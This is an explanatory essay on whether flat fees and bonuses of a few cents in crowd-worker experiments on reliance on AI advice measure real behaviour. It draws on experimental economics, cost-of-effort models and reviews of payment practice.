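# Do small payments in experiments on reliance on AI advice measure real behavior?

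## How experiments measure reliance on AI advice and what they pay

In experiments on reliance on AI advice, people make a series of decisions with recommendations from an AI system, which they may follow or not. Researchers use these experiments to find out when people rely on the advice too much or too little, and whether something like a warning or an explanation changes that. Most participants are crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Participants typically earn a flat fee of a few dollars, and about half of the studies also pay a bonus, often a few cents per correct answer.

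Such results are then used to describe people with different stakes, such as a doctor who may harm a patient by accepting a wrong reading from an AI system, whereas a crowd worker who accepts one loses five cents or nothing. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found lay participants in 20 of them. In 11, the experimenters themselves named as a limitation that they had used laypeople on tasks far removed from their expertise or stakes.

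### One trial

In an experiment on loan decisions, for example, the participant reads an applicant's file and clicks "approve" or "reject". The screen then shows the AI system's recommendation, perhaps with a line on how accurate the system is. The participant can keep or change the first answer, and the second answer is final. After the last file, the researchers pay the fee. If there is a bonus, they compare the final answers with the known outcomes and add, say, five cents for each correct answer. The *User Interaction Dataset for CSCW 2023 paper* (2025), released by Delft University of Technology, contains loan decisions made before and after participants saw the advice.

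Researchers ask for an answer before and after showing the AI's advice so that they can tell whether the advice changed it. Without the first answer, a participant who rejects an application that the AI also rejected may have followed the advice or may have thought so all along. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis collected both answers, and 4 showed the advice from the start (some ran both designs). Asking for a first answer makes the task less realistic, since it may make people think harder than they would at work, where the recommendation is often already on the screen. In 7 of the 22 experiments, the researchers also simulated the AI system, which let them decide in advance where the advice would be wrong.

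### What counts as reliance

Reliance means letting AI advice determine or shift one's own decision, and researchers measure it by behavior. Trust is an attitude, which they usually measure with a questionnaire. A trust rating does not measure reliance because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, someone may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or report high trust in a system that merely happens to agree with them.

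In a hypothetical experiment, a participant judges 20 loan applications with advice from an AI that is right on 14 of them and wrong on 6.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her first answer matched the advice | 8 cases, kept all 8 | 2 cases, kept both |
| Her first answer differed | 6 cases, switched in 3 | 4 cases, switched in 3 |

She met advice that contradicted her 10 times and switched 6 times, so by the simplest measure her reliance is 60%.

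Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, or worse than one's own judgment. Her final answer matched the wrong advice in 5 of 6 cases, or 83%. Underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right, or better than one's own judgment. She rejected correct advice in 3 of 14 cases, or 21%.

Those percentages depend heavily on which cases go into the denominator. In two of the five cases of "overreliance", she had already given the same wrong answer before she saw any advice. Schemmer and colleagues, whose objection Raees and Papangelis report, therefore count only cases where exactly one of the first answer and the advice was correct. Counted this way, she overrelied in 3 of 4 cases (75%) and underrelied in 3 of 6 (50%). Her underreliance rate more than doubles, although her behavior is the same. Ten of the 22 experiments use the older count and ten use the newer one, so the "underreliance"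 rates in two papers may not be comparable.

Accuracy is an even worse substitute. She had 12 answers right both before and after the advice, because her three good switches and three bad ones cancelled out. Her accuracy alone would suggest that the advice had no effect on her, although it changed six of her answers.

For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

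Someone who first guesses 200, sees advice of 300 and settles on 240 has a weight of advice of 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the participant adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, and it gives a negative weight when someone moves away from the advice. The weight alone doesn't show whether the participant relied on the advice by the right amount. If the true value is 290, this person should have moved much further, but if it is 210, the move increased the error from 10 to 30.

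### Why economists pay for choices

None of these measures distinguishes a participant who weighed the advice and misjudged it from one who just wanted to finish quickly. Experimental economists have a theory of payment, going back to Vernon Smith, that is meant to deal with the second kind of participant. Smith's *Experimental economics* (1976) starts from the premise that one can learn about the economy at large from the laboratory behavior of "suitably motivated" people, and most of the theory is about what makes motivation suitable.

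His method was to pay people so that they would care about something with no value of its own. In a market experiment, the researcher assigns a buyer a value for an abstract good, say $5, and promises to pay the difference between that value and the price. A buyer who gets the good for $3 takes home $2, and so has a reason to buy it without wanting the good itself. Similarly, a bonus for correct loan decisions makes the participant want the right answer about an applicant who will never receive a loan.

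This works only if certain conditions hold. Smith set them out more fully in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982), and Harrison restated them precisely in *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists* (1994). One is that participants must always prefer more money to less, which is seldom a worry with crowd workers.

The rewards must also be salient, meaning that pay depends on what participants choose and that they understand how. Cox and Sadiraj note in *Incentives*, a handbook chapter, that a fixed participation fee is therefore not salient. It gives people a reason to turn up and finish but no reason to answer correctly.

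Then comes payoff dominance. The difference in pay between choices has to outweigh effort, boredom and whatever else is on the participant's mind. Harrison writes the condition as

v₀ > vₐ + δ

where v₀ is the reward for the choice that the hypothesis predicts, vₐ the reward for the alternative, and δ the subjective cost to the participant of making the first choice instead of the second. In the loan task, v₀ could be what one earns on average by checking the file against the advice, and vₐ what one earns by clicking "accept". If checking brings in half a cent more per file, the condition holds only for people who would do the checking for less than half a cent. A bonus can thus be perfectly salient and still fail, all the more so where the payoff curve is nearly level around its best point (a flat maximum) and even large departures from the best choice cost almost nothing.

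Since nobody observes δ, Harrison advises reporting the range of δ values for which a design would satisfy the condition and letting readers judge whether that range is plausible.

Cox and Sadiraj describe this difficulty as two different problems. The experimenter wants to see what a person would choose if deciding took no effort, but the participant takes that effort into account. In studies of AI advice, the easiest action depends on when the advice appears. Accepting the advice is easiest when it is shown from the start, but keeping the first answer may be easiest when participants have already given one. The same lack of effort can therefore look like overreliance in one experiment and underreliance in another. Larger payments will not always fix this because, as Cox and Sadiraj note, they may do little for someone who has misunderstood the task without realizing it.

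Harrison tested how much the conditions matter in practice using the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people contradict expected utility theory, the standard model of choice under risk. With imaginary prizes, 7 of 20 students gave contradictory answers. With real prizes, 3 of 20 did, and only 1 of 20 did under a scheme that also removed the effect of attitudes to risk, so that a contradiction clearly cost money. I would not conclude much from groups of twenty, and Harrison also warns against reading the exact numbers closely.

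Conlisk had earlier found that the contradictions nearly vanished in an unpaid practice round with small prizes, which suggests that the imaginary millions in the classic version caused some of them. But Harrison's unpaid students also faced small prizes, and seven of them still contradicted themselves. The experiment is a reason to take the conditions seriously, but it does not show how often they change a result.

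Stakes are real when choices have actual consequences, either for certain or with a stated probability, and hypothetical when participants only imagine the consequences. Performance pay depends on how good the answers are, unlike a flat fee. A single experiment can combine all three. For example, a crowd worker who plays a bank officer for five cents per correct answer has real stakes of five cents and hypothetical stakes of a bad loan. The study is usually about the hypothetical stakes.

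### What researchers pay

The best count comes from *Incentive-Tuning*, for which Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) read 97 papers on decisions with AI assistance and extracted every passage about pay. They included only experiments with crowd workers, which excludes studies that relied solely on students or a company's own staff. The papers run up to November 2023. Those published through 2021 come from an existing list of 81 studies and the later ones from six computing conferences, so the review represents human–computer interaction better than psychology or management research.

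| What the paper describes | Papers (of 97) |
|---|---|
| Base payment and bonus | 47 |
| Base payment only | 36 |
| Bonus only | 5 |
| Neither | 9 |

Two of these figures differ from those Kaur and colleagues printed. They report 47 papers with both a base payment and a bonus, 41 with only a base payment and 5 with only a bonus. Those add up to 93, but only 88 papers describe any payment. Since 83 papers mention base pay and 52 mention a bonus, 47 must mention both, which leaves 36 with only base pay. The printed 41 is evidently the number of papers with only one of the two components (36 plus 5). Kaur and colleagues also report 8 papers that do not mention pay, but 97 minus 88 is 9.

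More than a third of the papers describe a base payment and no bonus, so their experiments, as described, fail the salience condition. At most 52 papers, the ones with a bonus, meet it. Some of these bonuses reward people for completing a survey or depend on luck alone, but performance pay is the most common kind.

The payments are small, and the rules for earning them vary more than the amounts do. Among the examples that Kaur and colleagues quote, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat $2.50. Lai, Liu and Tan paid $2.50 plus five cents for every review that a participant labeled correctly. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy added five cents for a correct prediction and deducted two cents for a wrong one, a difference of seven cents. Alqaraawi and colleagues paid much more per correct answer, at 50 pence.

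Other payment schemes are harder to interpret. Dressel and Farid paid $1, plus a $5 bonus to anyone whose accuracy exceeded 65%. The bonus is large, but one more correct answer earns nothing for a participant who is already well above the threshold or too far below to reach it. Lu and Yin picked one prediction at random and paid $1 if it was correct, so over 20 predictions, each correct one would be worth an expected five cents. Biran and McKeown rewarded the two annotators who earned the most virtual money. Such a contest gives people a reason to care about rank, which can require different choices than maximizing accuracy does.

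Most papers give no reason for the size of the base payment, and the few that give one cite a minimum wage or the platform's recommendation. Kaur and colleagues found hardly any discussion of how researchers chose bonus amounts, and only a couple of papers took their payout rule from earlier literature. In 36 of the 97 papers, the researchers state a purpose for their incentives, mostly to make the experiment more realistic. Twelve papers discuss how the pay may have affected the results.

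Only five papers discuss how participants were told about the pay. This should concern a reviewer most, because salience requires that participants understand the payment rule, and the other papers give little information for checking whether they did. Making the rule clear takes little effort. Green and Chen explained the reward in the tutorial and included a question about it in the comprehension test.

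Kaur and colleagues respond with a five-step framework. The researcher states the purpose of the incentives, sets the base payment, designs the bonus (its size, its type, the measure of performance and the rule for converting performance into money), collects participants' views of the pay, and afterwards considers how the scheme may have affected the findings. The framework comes with a reporting template that has blanks for the average and median payment, the maximum bonus and the reason for the base amount.

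Kaur and colleagues try the framework out on a trip-planning experiment by Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, two of whom also wrote the review. Participants received £8 an hour plus £0.20 for each accurate response, and earned £8.44 an hour on average, which suggests the bonus made up about a twentieth of their earnings. Kaur and colleagues consider paying extra for correct answers when the AI is wrong, to discourage blind acceptance, but decide against it because the experiment was about how people naturally rely on AI, and the bonus would pay them for the behavior under study. That decision seems right for a study meant to describe behavior.

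The framework gives less guidance on the size of the bonus. It recommends starting from what similar studies paid and adjusting the amount after a pilot in which participants rate the pay for fairness and satisfaction. But most similar studies gave no reason for the amounts they chose, and participants can consider a bonus fair even if it is too small to make them look at the file again. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish how much incentives designed this way would influence behavior.

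### Three things "trustworthy" can mean

Even an experiment that met all of Smith's conditions would only show how people behave in that experiment. Smith used the term parallelism for the separate claim that laboratory results carry over to the outside world. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture notes on the conditions, claims only that experiments supply provocative examples that are worth considering in the field, with no guarantee that they will hold there.

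How much of an experiment's result must carry over to real behavior depends on how the result will be used. Suppose crowd workers paid a flat fee accept wrong advice 60% of the time, and 45% of the time when the screen shows a warning.

The strongest interpretation is that the average level also holds outside the experiment, so people with real stakes would accept wrong advice about 60% of the time without the warning. A hospital would need this to be true to predict how many of an AI system's errors its staff will accept.

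The result can also be read as an estimate of the intervention's effect. If the real rates of overreliance were 30% without the warning and 15% with it, the experiment's 60% and 45% would have greatly overstated the level but correctly measured the warning's effect as a drop of 15 percentage points. The relative effect would still be wrong, because the warning cut overreliance by a quarter in the experiment and by half in reality, so a paper should choose one scale. Economists call the bias classical hypothetical bias when stakes shift the average outcome and interactive hypothetical bias when they shift a treatment's effect.

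On the weakest reading, the experiment only has to get the direction of the effect right. If the real figures are 30% without the warning and 27% with it, the warning helps, though far less than in the experiment. Knowing the direction is enough for a designer choosing between two screens that cost the same, but not for one deciding whether the warning is worth the time it takes. If the real figures are 30% and 33%, the experiment got even the direction wrong, and a designer who relied on it would add a warning that does harm.

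Anyone asking whether small payments measure real behavior therefore has to specify whether they mean the level of reliance, the size of an effect, or only its direction. The question is then whether that result would be the same if participants who earned a flat fee or a few cents per correct answer instead stood to gain or lose what is at stake in the decisions the study is about.

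## Working out what a careful decision is worth to the participant

A participant offered a bonus of five cents per correct answer usually gains less than five cents by deciding carefully. If studying a loan file for longer raises her chance of being right from 70% to 75%, the extra effort earns her a quarter of a cent on average. A researcher can calculate this figure before recruiting anyone, and a reviewer can often calculate it from the paper. Experimental economists used this kind of calculation in a dispute about auctions.

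### Cheap mistakes in auctions

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A lower bid leaves more profit if it wins but is less likely to win. Suppose the experimenter privately assigns each of four bidders a value for the item, drawn at random between $0 and $10. If they all care only about their average earnings (economists call this risk neutrality), theory predicts that each will bid three quarters of their assigned value.

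In the laboratory, people bid more than the risk-neutral theory predicts. James Cox, James Walker and Vernon Smith took this as evidence against the theory. They preferred to explain the higher bids by risk aversion, since someone who dislikes risk will give up some profit for a better chance of winning.

In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Harrison (1989) objected that experimenters measured mistakes by comparing actual bids with predicted bids. He thought it more natural to compare expected earnings. In the auction above, a bidder with a value of $5 should bid $3.75, which wins one time in eight and earns 15.6 cents on average. If she bids $4.25 instead, she earns an average of 13.6 cents, so a 50-cent error in her bid costs her 2 cents. Harrison concluded that the evidence was too weak to reject the simple theory.

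This is the flat-maximum critique. Harrison later expressed it using δ, the subjective cost of choosing the better answer. If an answer earns the participant less than the best answer would, but by an amount smaller than δ, choosing it is no evidence against the theory. According to Harrison, nearly all the observations in many experiments inadvertently fell within this range.

Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) objected, among other things, that Harrison reported only median losses. A mistake in a middling bid costs little because the bid rarely wins, but mistakes are expensive for bidders who are likely to win. For a bidder whose value is $10, the best bid is $7.50, which already beats any rival who follows the theory, so bidding $8 wastes the full 50 cents. In one series of their experiments, subjects earned an average of $22.48 per experiment, compared with the $48.42 that risk-neutral bidding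 would have earned.

Tripling the payoffs had no significant effect on bids. Neither did raising them as much as twentyfold, and what movement there was took bids further from the risk-neutral prediction. If people had overbid only because overbidding cost them little, higher payoffs should have lowered their bids.

Standard theory predicts that people will choose whatever earns them the most, even if other choices earn almost as much. If the size of the difference changes what they choose, they must also care about something other than the money, such as saving effort or the pleasure of winning.

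Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, tested the critique by varying the cost of overbidding between two treatments. Subjects overbid in both, but more in the treatment where overbidding cost less. A model with both random error and risk aversion fitted their bids, which suggests that the cost of a mistake affects how often people make it but only partly explains why they do.

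### When it pays to accept the AI's answer

For AI advice, the corresponding calculation comes from Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case independently. A correct final answer earns a reward γ and a wrong one costs a penalty β. Solving also costs effort λ, whether or not the answer turns out to be right. The AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H. The expected values are

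accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

solve: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (P_AI − P_H)(γ + β) + λ. A rational person accepts the advice when this is at least zero, that is, when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is the accuracy a person will give up to avoid the effort. Without it, the rule would be to follow whoever is more likely to be right.

In their own experiment, participants classified distorted photographs for 6p per correct answer, with no deduction for errors. They had five minutes for 30 images, or ten seconds each. They earned £1.81 for a median of 12 minutes, which is about £9 an hour or 0.25p a second. If solving an image takes ten seconds longer than accepting the AI's label, λ is 2.5p, and dividing that by the 6p reward gives 0.42. The participant should therefore accept the AI's answer unless her own accuracy exceeds the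 AI's by more than about 42 percentage points.

| Pay per correct answer | Lead over the AI needed before ten seconds of thought pay off |
|---|---|
| 1p | no lead is enough |
| 6p | 42 percentage points |
| 25p | 10 points |
| £1 | 2.5 points |
| £6 | 0.4 points |

A participant might be right 85% of the time on images where the AI is right 65% of the time. Solving an image herself earns her 1.2p more on average than accepting the AI's answer, but takes time worth 2.5p to her, so she accepts it. This is overreliance by the usual definition, even though she has judged both the AI's accuracy and her own correctly. Holstein and colleagues conclude that overreliance can arise even under perfect information, and went on to test a bonus for answering independently.

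The rule depends only on the sum γ + β, so deducting an amount for wrong answers gives the same incentive as adding that amount to the reward. With a flat fee, γ and β are both zero, and a participant who cared only about money and effort would accept every recommendation, including those she knew to be wrong.

The least certain number in the calculation is λ, the value of the participant's time. Average earnings are a reasonable first guess, but someone filling an idle half hour may value the time much less. A time limit can raise λ. If a participant is about to run out of time, spending ten seconds on one image leaves ten fewer for the next. If the AI's label for that next image is right two times in three, accepting it would earn 4p on average, so λ is at least 4p and the required lead rises to 67 points. A paper should therefore report the result for several values of λ, as Harrison advised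 for δ.

The model also leaves out checking the AI's answer, which people often do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats checking as a third option with its own cost. Checking can take much less time than working out an answer from scratch. If it takes three seconds, it costs the participant 0.75p in time, and at 6p per correct answer it is worthwhile once it raises accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over accepting the answer unchecked. Making advice easy to check can therefore strengthen the incentive to be careful as much as a larger bonus would.

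### The same calculation for numerical estimates

When participants estimate a quantity, they can also move part of the way toward the advice. Suppose a participant's own errors average zero and have a variance of 400, so that she is typically off by about 20 units. The AI's errors also average zero, with a variance of 100, and are independent of hers. If she gives the advice a weight w, her expected squared error is

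100w² + 400(1 − w)²

This is smallest at w = 0.8, where it equals 80. The best answer still gives her own estimate a weight of 0.2, because independent errors partly cancel out.

Now suppose each estimate pays 10 cents minus 0.01 cent per unit of squared error. (For simplicity, very large errors can make the payment negative.)

| Weight of advice | Expected squared error | Expected pay | Loss compared with the best weight |
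|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 6.00 cents | 3.20 cents |
| 0.3 | 205 | 7.95 cents | 1.25 cents |
| 0.5 | 125 | 8.75 cents | 0.45 cents |
| 0.8 | 80 | 9.20 cents | none |
| 1 | 100 | 9.00 cents | 0.20 cents |

A participant who gives the advice a weight of w loses 5(w − 0.8)² cents per estimate, so her loss grows with the square of the distance from the best weight, 0.8. Averaging her own guess with the advice looks like serious underreliance, but it costs her only 0.45 cents per estimate, or 9 cents over 20 estimates. Copying the advice costs only 0.2 cents per estimate and saves her the trouble of weighing the two numbers.

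If a warning lowered the average weight of advice from 0.5 to 0.3, the experimenter would probably call this a large effect, but for the participants it is a difference of 0.8 cents per estimate. Raising the 10 cents in the payment rule to 50 would increase participants' pay without making a good estimate worth any more.

### How much the information on the screen is worth

A payment rule can include large penalties and still give participants little reason to look at the information they are supposed to use. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, propose checking for this before an experiment runs. They calculate how much more an ideal participant would earn with the information than without it. This difference is the most a participant can gain by using the information.

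In one example, participants decide whether to salt a parking lot. They lose 100 points if they don't salt before a freeze and 10 points if they salt needlessly. The chance of a freeze is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, each equally likely, and the forecast shows which one applies.

Without a forecast, the best policy is never to salt, which loses an average of 7.96 points per decision. With a forecast, the best policy is to salt on the two riskier kinds of day, which reduces the average loss to 5.69 points. The forecast is therefore worth 2.27 points per decision, although the worst mistake loses 100 points. If the experimenter paid one cent for every ten points, an ideal participant would gain less than a quarter of a cent per decision from reading the forecast.

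In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to AI advice after the data have been collected. They measure the payoff people lose rather than how far their rate of reliance is from the ideal rate, because that distance can be large even when the loss is small. If the AI and the person are equally uninformed, for example, any rate between 0% and 100% yields about the same payoff. The framework divides the loss into a part due to following the AI too often or too rarely and a part due to following it in the wrong cases.

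Suppose that over 100 decisions, a participant would get 70 right by always following the AI and 65 by always following her own judgment. An ideal participant, who chose the better source each time, would get 80. The real participant gets 68, and an ideal participant who followed the AI as often as she did would get 78. She therefore loses 2 answers by relying on the AI at the wrong rate and 10 by relying on it in the wrong cases. Telling her to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would help little.

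Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the ideal participant's gain over the better single source, which is 10 answers here. The resulting shares are 0.2 and 1.0, which makes the second failure look very large. But at 6p per answer, the 12 lost answers are worth only 72p over 100 decisions. At £9 an hour, that is about three seconds of a participant's time per decision. Papers that report these shares should also report the losses in money.

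### Overreliance as a choice

Some years before the Holstein model, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) brought costs and benefits into research on AI advice in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier experiments had repeatedly found that people accepted wrong advice at least as often when it came with an explanation as when it didn't. Researchers tended to blame cognitive biases or misplaced trust, but Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that people were choosing sensibly. In many of those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone, so the explanation gave people no reason to stop accepting the advice.

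In five studies, 731 crowd workers had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI, usually 80% accurate, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first study, the highlighted route made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance when participants worked on the largest mazes, which were hardest to solve alone. In the second, participants accepted more wrong advice when the route was given as written directions ("left, up, right") than when it was highlighted. In one version of the third, the route turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, though that is a small group.

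In the fourth study, 114 participants each solved half of the large mazes for 1 cent per correct answer and half for 50 cents. They accepted wrong advice less often at 50 cents. Adding the highlighted route had a larger effect than the extra money (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model).

Even 50 cents is a weaker incentive to check the AI's advice than it seems. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes in this study, so perfect checking could raise a participant's accuracy by at most about 25 percentage points over accepting every answer. Checking was therefore worth up to 12.5 cents per maze in the half that paid 50 cents, and up to a quarter of a cent in the half that paid 1 cent. At the studies' basic rate of $4 for 20 minutes, 12.5 cents pays for about 38 seconds of checking, and a quarter of a cent pays for less than one second.

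The fifth study offers a way to measure effort instead of guessing it. Participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. After each choice, the computer adjusted the lower offer to approach the amount at which the participant would be indifferent between the two options. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for written directions. Since 100 credits were worth 10 cents, they valued the effort saved by the easier explanation at about 1.9 cents per maze. A researcher could run the same procedure in a pilot to estimate λ for the actual task.

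Showing an explanation is not enough to reduce the effort of checking an answer. The maze explanations were unusually good, since anyone who followed the route could see where it failed. The later paper *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) points out that links to sources make an answer easier to verify, but an explanation may only make the answer feel complete.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance in two studies, one with 264 participants finding shortest paths and one with 210 correcting text. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that people check more when checking is easier, because a partial explanation leaves them more of the work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had suggested that similar interventions also make accepting the advice more laborious, which could explain the result. But if a design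 can add work to either option, the theory will fit almost any result unless researchers measure beforehand how much effort each option takes.

### What a cheap mistake does not prove

These calculations support only the claim that a careful answer was worth half a penny. They don't show that participants therefore didn't bother to be careful, or that people with more at stake would do better.

It also assumes that the participants made a mistake. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices. Only 10 of those 39 gave any group of participants enough information to work out the best choice. If people do not know how often the AI is right or how the researchers will score them, they have to guess the quantities in Holstein's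 rule. Two participants who behave differently may then both be acting sensibly on different guesses.

When a participant makes a genuine mistake that loses them almost no money, the small stakes may not be the cause. In the first three maze studies, participants received $4 whatever they answered, so they had no financial reason to reject any advice. Yet they rejected more of it when the AI's errors were easier to see. They must have cared about being right for some other reason. People may work carefully out of pride or habit, and some participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

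Holstein's image task supports the same conclusion. The researchers had picked some images on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. If classifying these images takes any effort, accepting the AI's label is the better choice. Yet participants paid the ordinary 6p per correct answer accepted the label for only 48.5% of these images. Some may have overestimated their own accuracy, and others may have thought they had agreed to classify the images themselves. Either way, the formula with λ set at 2.5p would have predicted their behavior badly.

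A larger bonus may also fail to correct a misunderstanding of the task, as Cox and Sadiraj warned. To show that low pay caused a mistake, researchers have to change the pay and see whether the mistake becomes rarer. Mistakes became rarer when Vasconcelos and colleagues changed the pay in a maze experiment, but not when Cox and colleagues changed it in an auction experiment.

The last premise, that decisions outside the laboratory have higher stakes for the person who makes them, is doubtful for many routine decisions. A content moderator may judge hundreds of posts in a shift. One wrong removal may not affect her pay, while spending an extra ten seconds on each post makes it harder to meet a quota. Holstein and colleagues name content moderation, legal review and medical diagnosis as fields where heavy caseloads make extra effort burdensome and rewards may not reflect the value of independent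 judgment. For such work, a bonus of a few pence could be more realistic than one of £6.

An experiment needs to match the ratio of effort to consequences, λ/(γ + β), that the real decision-maker faces. Harm to others affects that ratio only to the extent that the decision-maker cares about it or has to answer for it. A doctor who would be deeply troubled by missing a tumor has a lot at stake in each scan, even on a fixed salary, so a participant earning 6p per image does not represent her well.

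## Deciding whether choices have to be paid for at all

If a careful answer earns the participant only half a penny, an experimenter may wonder why the money has to be real. It would be cheaper to ask people to imagine the bonus, or to imagine being a doctor whose patient may die. Many psychologists do this because they think participants take a task seriously whether or not their answers change their pay, but economists mostly refuse to. In *Experimental methods*, a 2026 review of the field's rules, Gneezy points out that the journal *Experimental Economics* considers only experiments with incentives.

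Smith's position was milder than the rule that grew out of it. He conceded in 1976 that role-playing often gives satisfactory results in simple tasks, but he expected imaginary profits to be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs", such as the effort of deciding. Both sides can now cite many studies, but most of the disagreement disappears once the studies are sorted by what they measure.

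### Effort

Imagined money is a poor substitute for real money when the outcome is how hard people work. Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026), in *Real incentives really matter*, ran two preregistered experiments with a decoding task. Some participants were told nothing about pay for performance, some imagined earning money for their output, and others earned it. Imagined pay produced a little more effort than no mention of pay, but real pay produced far more, and greatly increasing the imagined amounts did not close the gap.

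Drobner and colleagues also varied the flat fee. A higher fee made people work harder and respond more to imaginary rewards, but real performance pay produced the extra effort for much less money. In the 36 papers on AI advice that describe a base payment and no bonus, a generous fee would probably make participants somewhat more careful, but a bonus would probably do so at a lower cost.

More effort does not always produce better answers, though. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments that compared different levels of performance pay, including no pay. According to Gneezy's summary, the most common result was no change in average performance. Of the 186 studies of decision making that Hertwig and Ortmann reviewed, only ten compared paying with not paying, and in five of those payment had no significant main effect. Bonner and colleagues found that incentives improved performance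 in about half of the studies they reviewed. Enke and colleagues tested payments above a month's income on well-known reasoning errors and found that even these brought little improvement.

These results are compatible with those of Drobner and colleagues if payment makes participants spend more time and attention, and if doing so helps in some tasks but not in others. Ten more seconds spent following a highlighted route through a maze will probably reveal where it crosses a wall, while a layperson who stares at a chest X-ray for ten more seconds will probably learn nothing. A designer can find out which kind of task they have by varying the time allowed in a pilot and checking whether participants with more time are right more often. Comparing participants who choose to take longer with those who don't is a weaker test, because the slower participants may also be more able.

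Camerer and Hogarth found the largest effects of pay in judgment and decision tasks, which include those in AI-advice experiments. They also found that pay brought answers closer to the best one even when the average did not change. That may only mean less noise when the answer is a numerical estimate, but in a yes-or-no task noise also changes the average.

Suppose attentive participants accept wrong advice 20% of the time, and a warning reduces this to 10%. If 30% of the sample click at random between two options, they accept wrong advice half the time, with or without the warning. The experiment will show overreliance of 29% without the warning and 22% with it. The level without the warning is nine points too high, and the warning's effect is three points too small. A bonus that did nothing except make the random clickers pay attention would correct both figures.

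### What people say they would pay or accept

Economists have compared hypothetical with real payments most often in studies of willingness to pay. Governments use surveys to value things that nobody sells, such as a clean coastline, and the worry is that people overstate what they would pay because they don't have to pay it. Murphy and colleagues (2005) combined 28 studies that had obtained both hypothetical and actual payments with the same method. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payment was 1.35, so in the typical comparison people who said they would pay $13.50 actually paid $10. That overstatement is substantial, but much smaller than the factor of two or three that many economists had assumed.

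People don't always overstate what they would pay when their choices are unpaid, either. Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler (2025), in *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ...*, randomly assigned more than 2,100 private investors in Germany and France to paid or unpaid investment choices. The unpaid group was not willing to pay significantly more for sustainable investments than the paid group. Blumenschein and colleagues' participants did overstate what they would buy, but the researchers could not detect a difference from real purchases when they counted only the yes answers that participants were "definitely sure" about. A follow-up question about certainty may therefore remove some of the bias at almost no cost.

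All of these comparisons concern the level of an answer. *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024), an experiment on data sharing, shows that similar levels can mislead. The researchers asked Amazon customers to share their data and offered some of them a bonus. They also used a control group, which was offered no bonus, to estimate how many people would share for an imagined one.

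| Bonus | Shared for a real bonus | Would share for an imagined bonus |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 72.0% | 78.1% |
| $0.20 | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| $0.50 | 83.0% | 79.2% |

Averaged over the three amounts, the two columns differ by only 1.4 percentage points (77.2% and 78.6%). But raising the real bonus from 5 to 50 cents increased sharing by 11 percentage points, while raising the imagined bonus by the same amount increased it by 1.1. Comparing only the averages would miss this difference. A second version of the experiment, which the researchers call transparent, gave nearly the same result, with increases of 10.3 points for real bonuses and 1.2 for imagined ones. People could say roughly whether they would share their data, but not how much the money would affect their decision.

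Researchers cannot learn how participants respond to a reward or penalty by asking them to imagine one. More generally, Fitzgerald (2026) argues in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* that treatment effects can differ between real and hypothetical stakes even when average outcomes are the same.

### Patience and risk

The best evidence that unpaid choices can match paid ones comes from experiments on patience. Researchers give people a list of choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and note where they switch. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2025) gave these lists to 2,038 people in a laboratory in Spain, in the field in Nigeria and online in the UK. They compared real payment, hypothetical payment and a one-in-ten chance of real payment. On four measures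 of patience, they could rule out a difference of more than 0.18 standard deviations between real payment and either cheaper method.

In a meta-analysis of experiments on patience, Matousek and colleagues (2022) also found no systematic difference between results with real rewards and results with imagined ones. Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2021) and Hackethal and colleagues (2023), in separate studies of attitudes to risk, found no significant average difference between paid and unpaid choices.

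Gneezy suggests that questions like these might not need payment, because most people already know whether they would rather have £10 today or £12 next month. Answering takes little effort and they have no motive to lie, so payment would do little to improve their answers.

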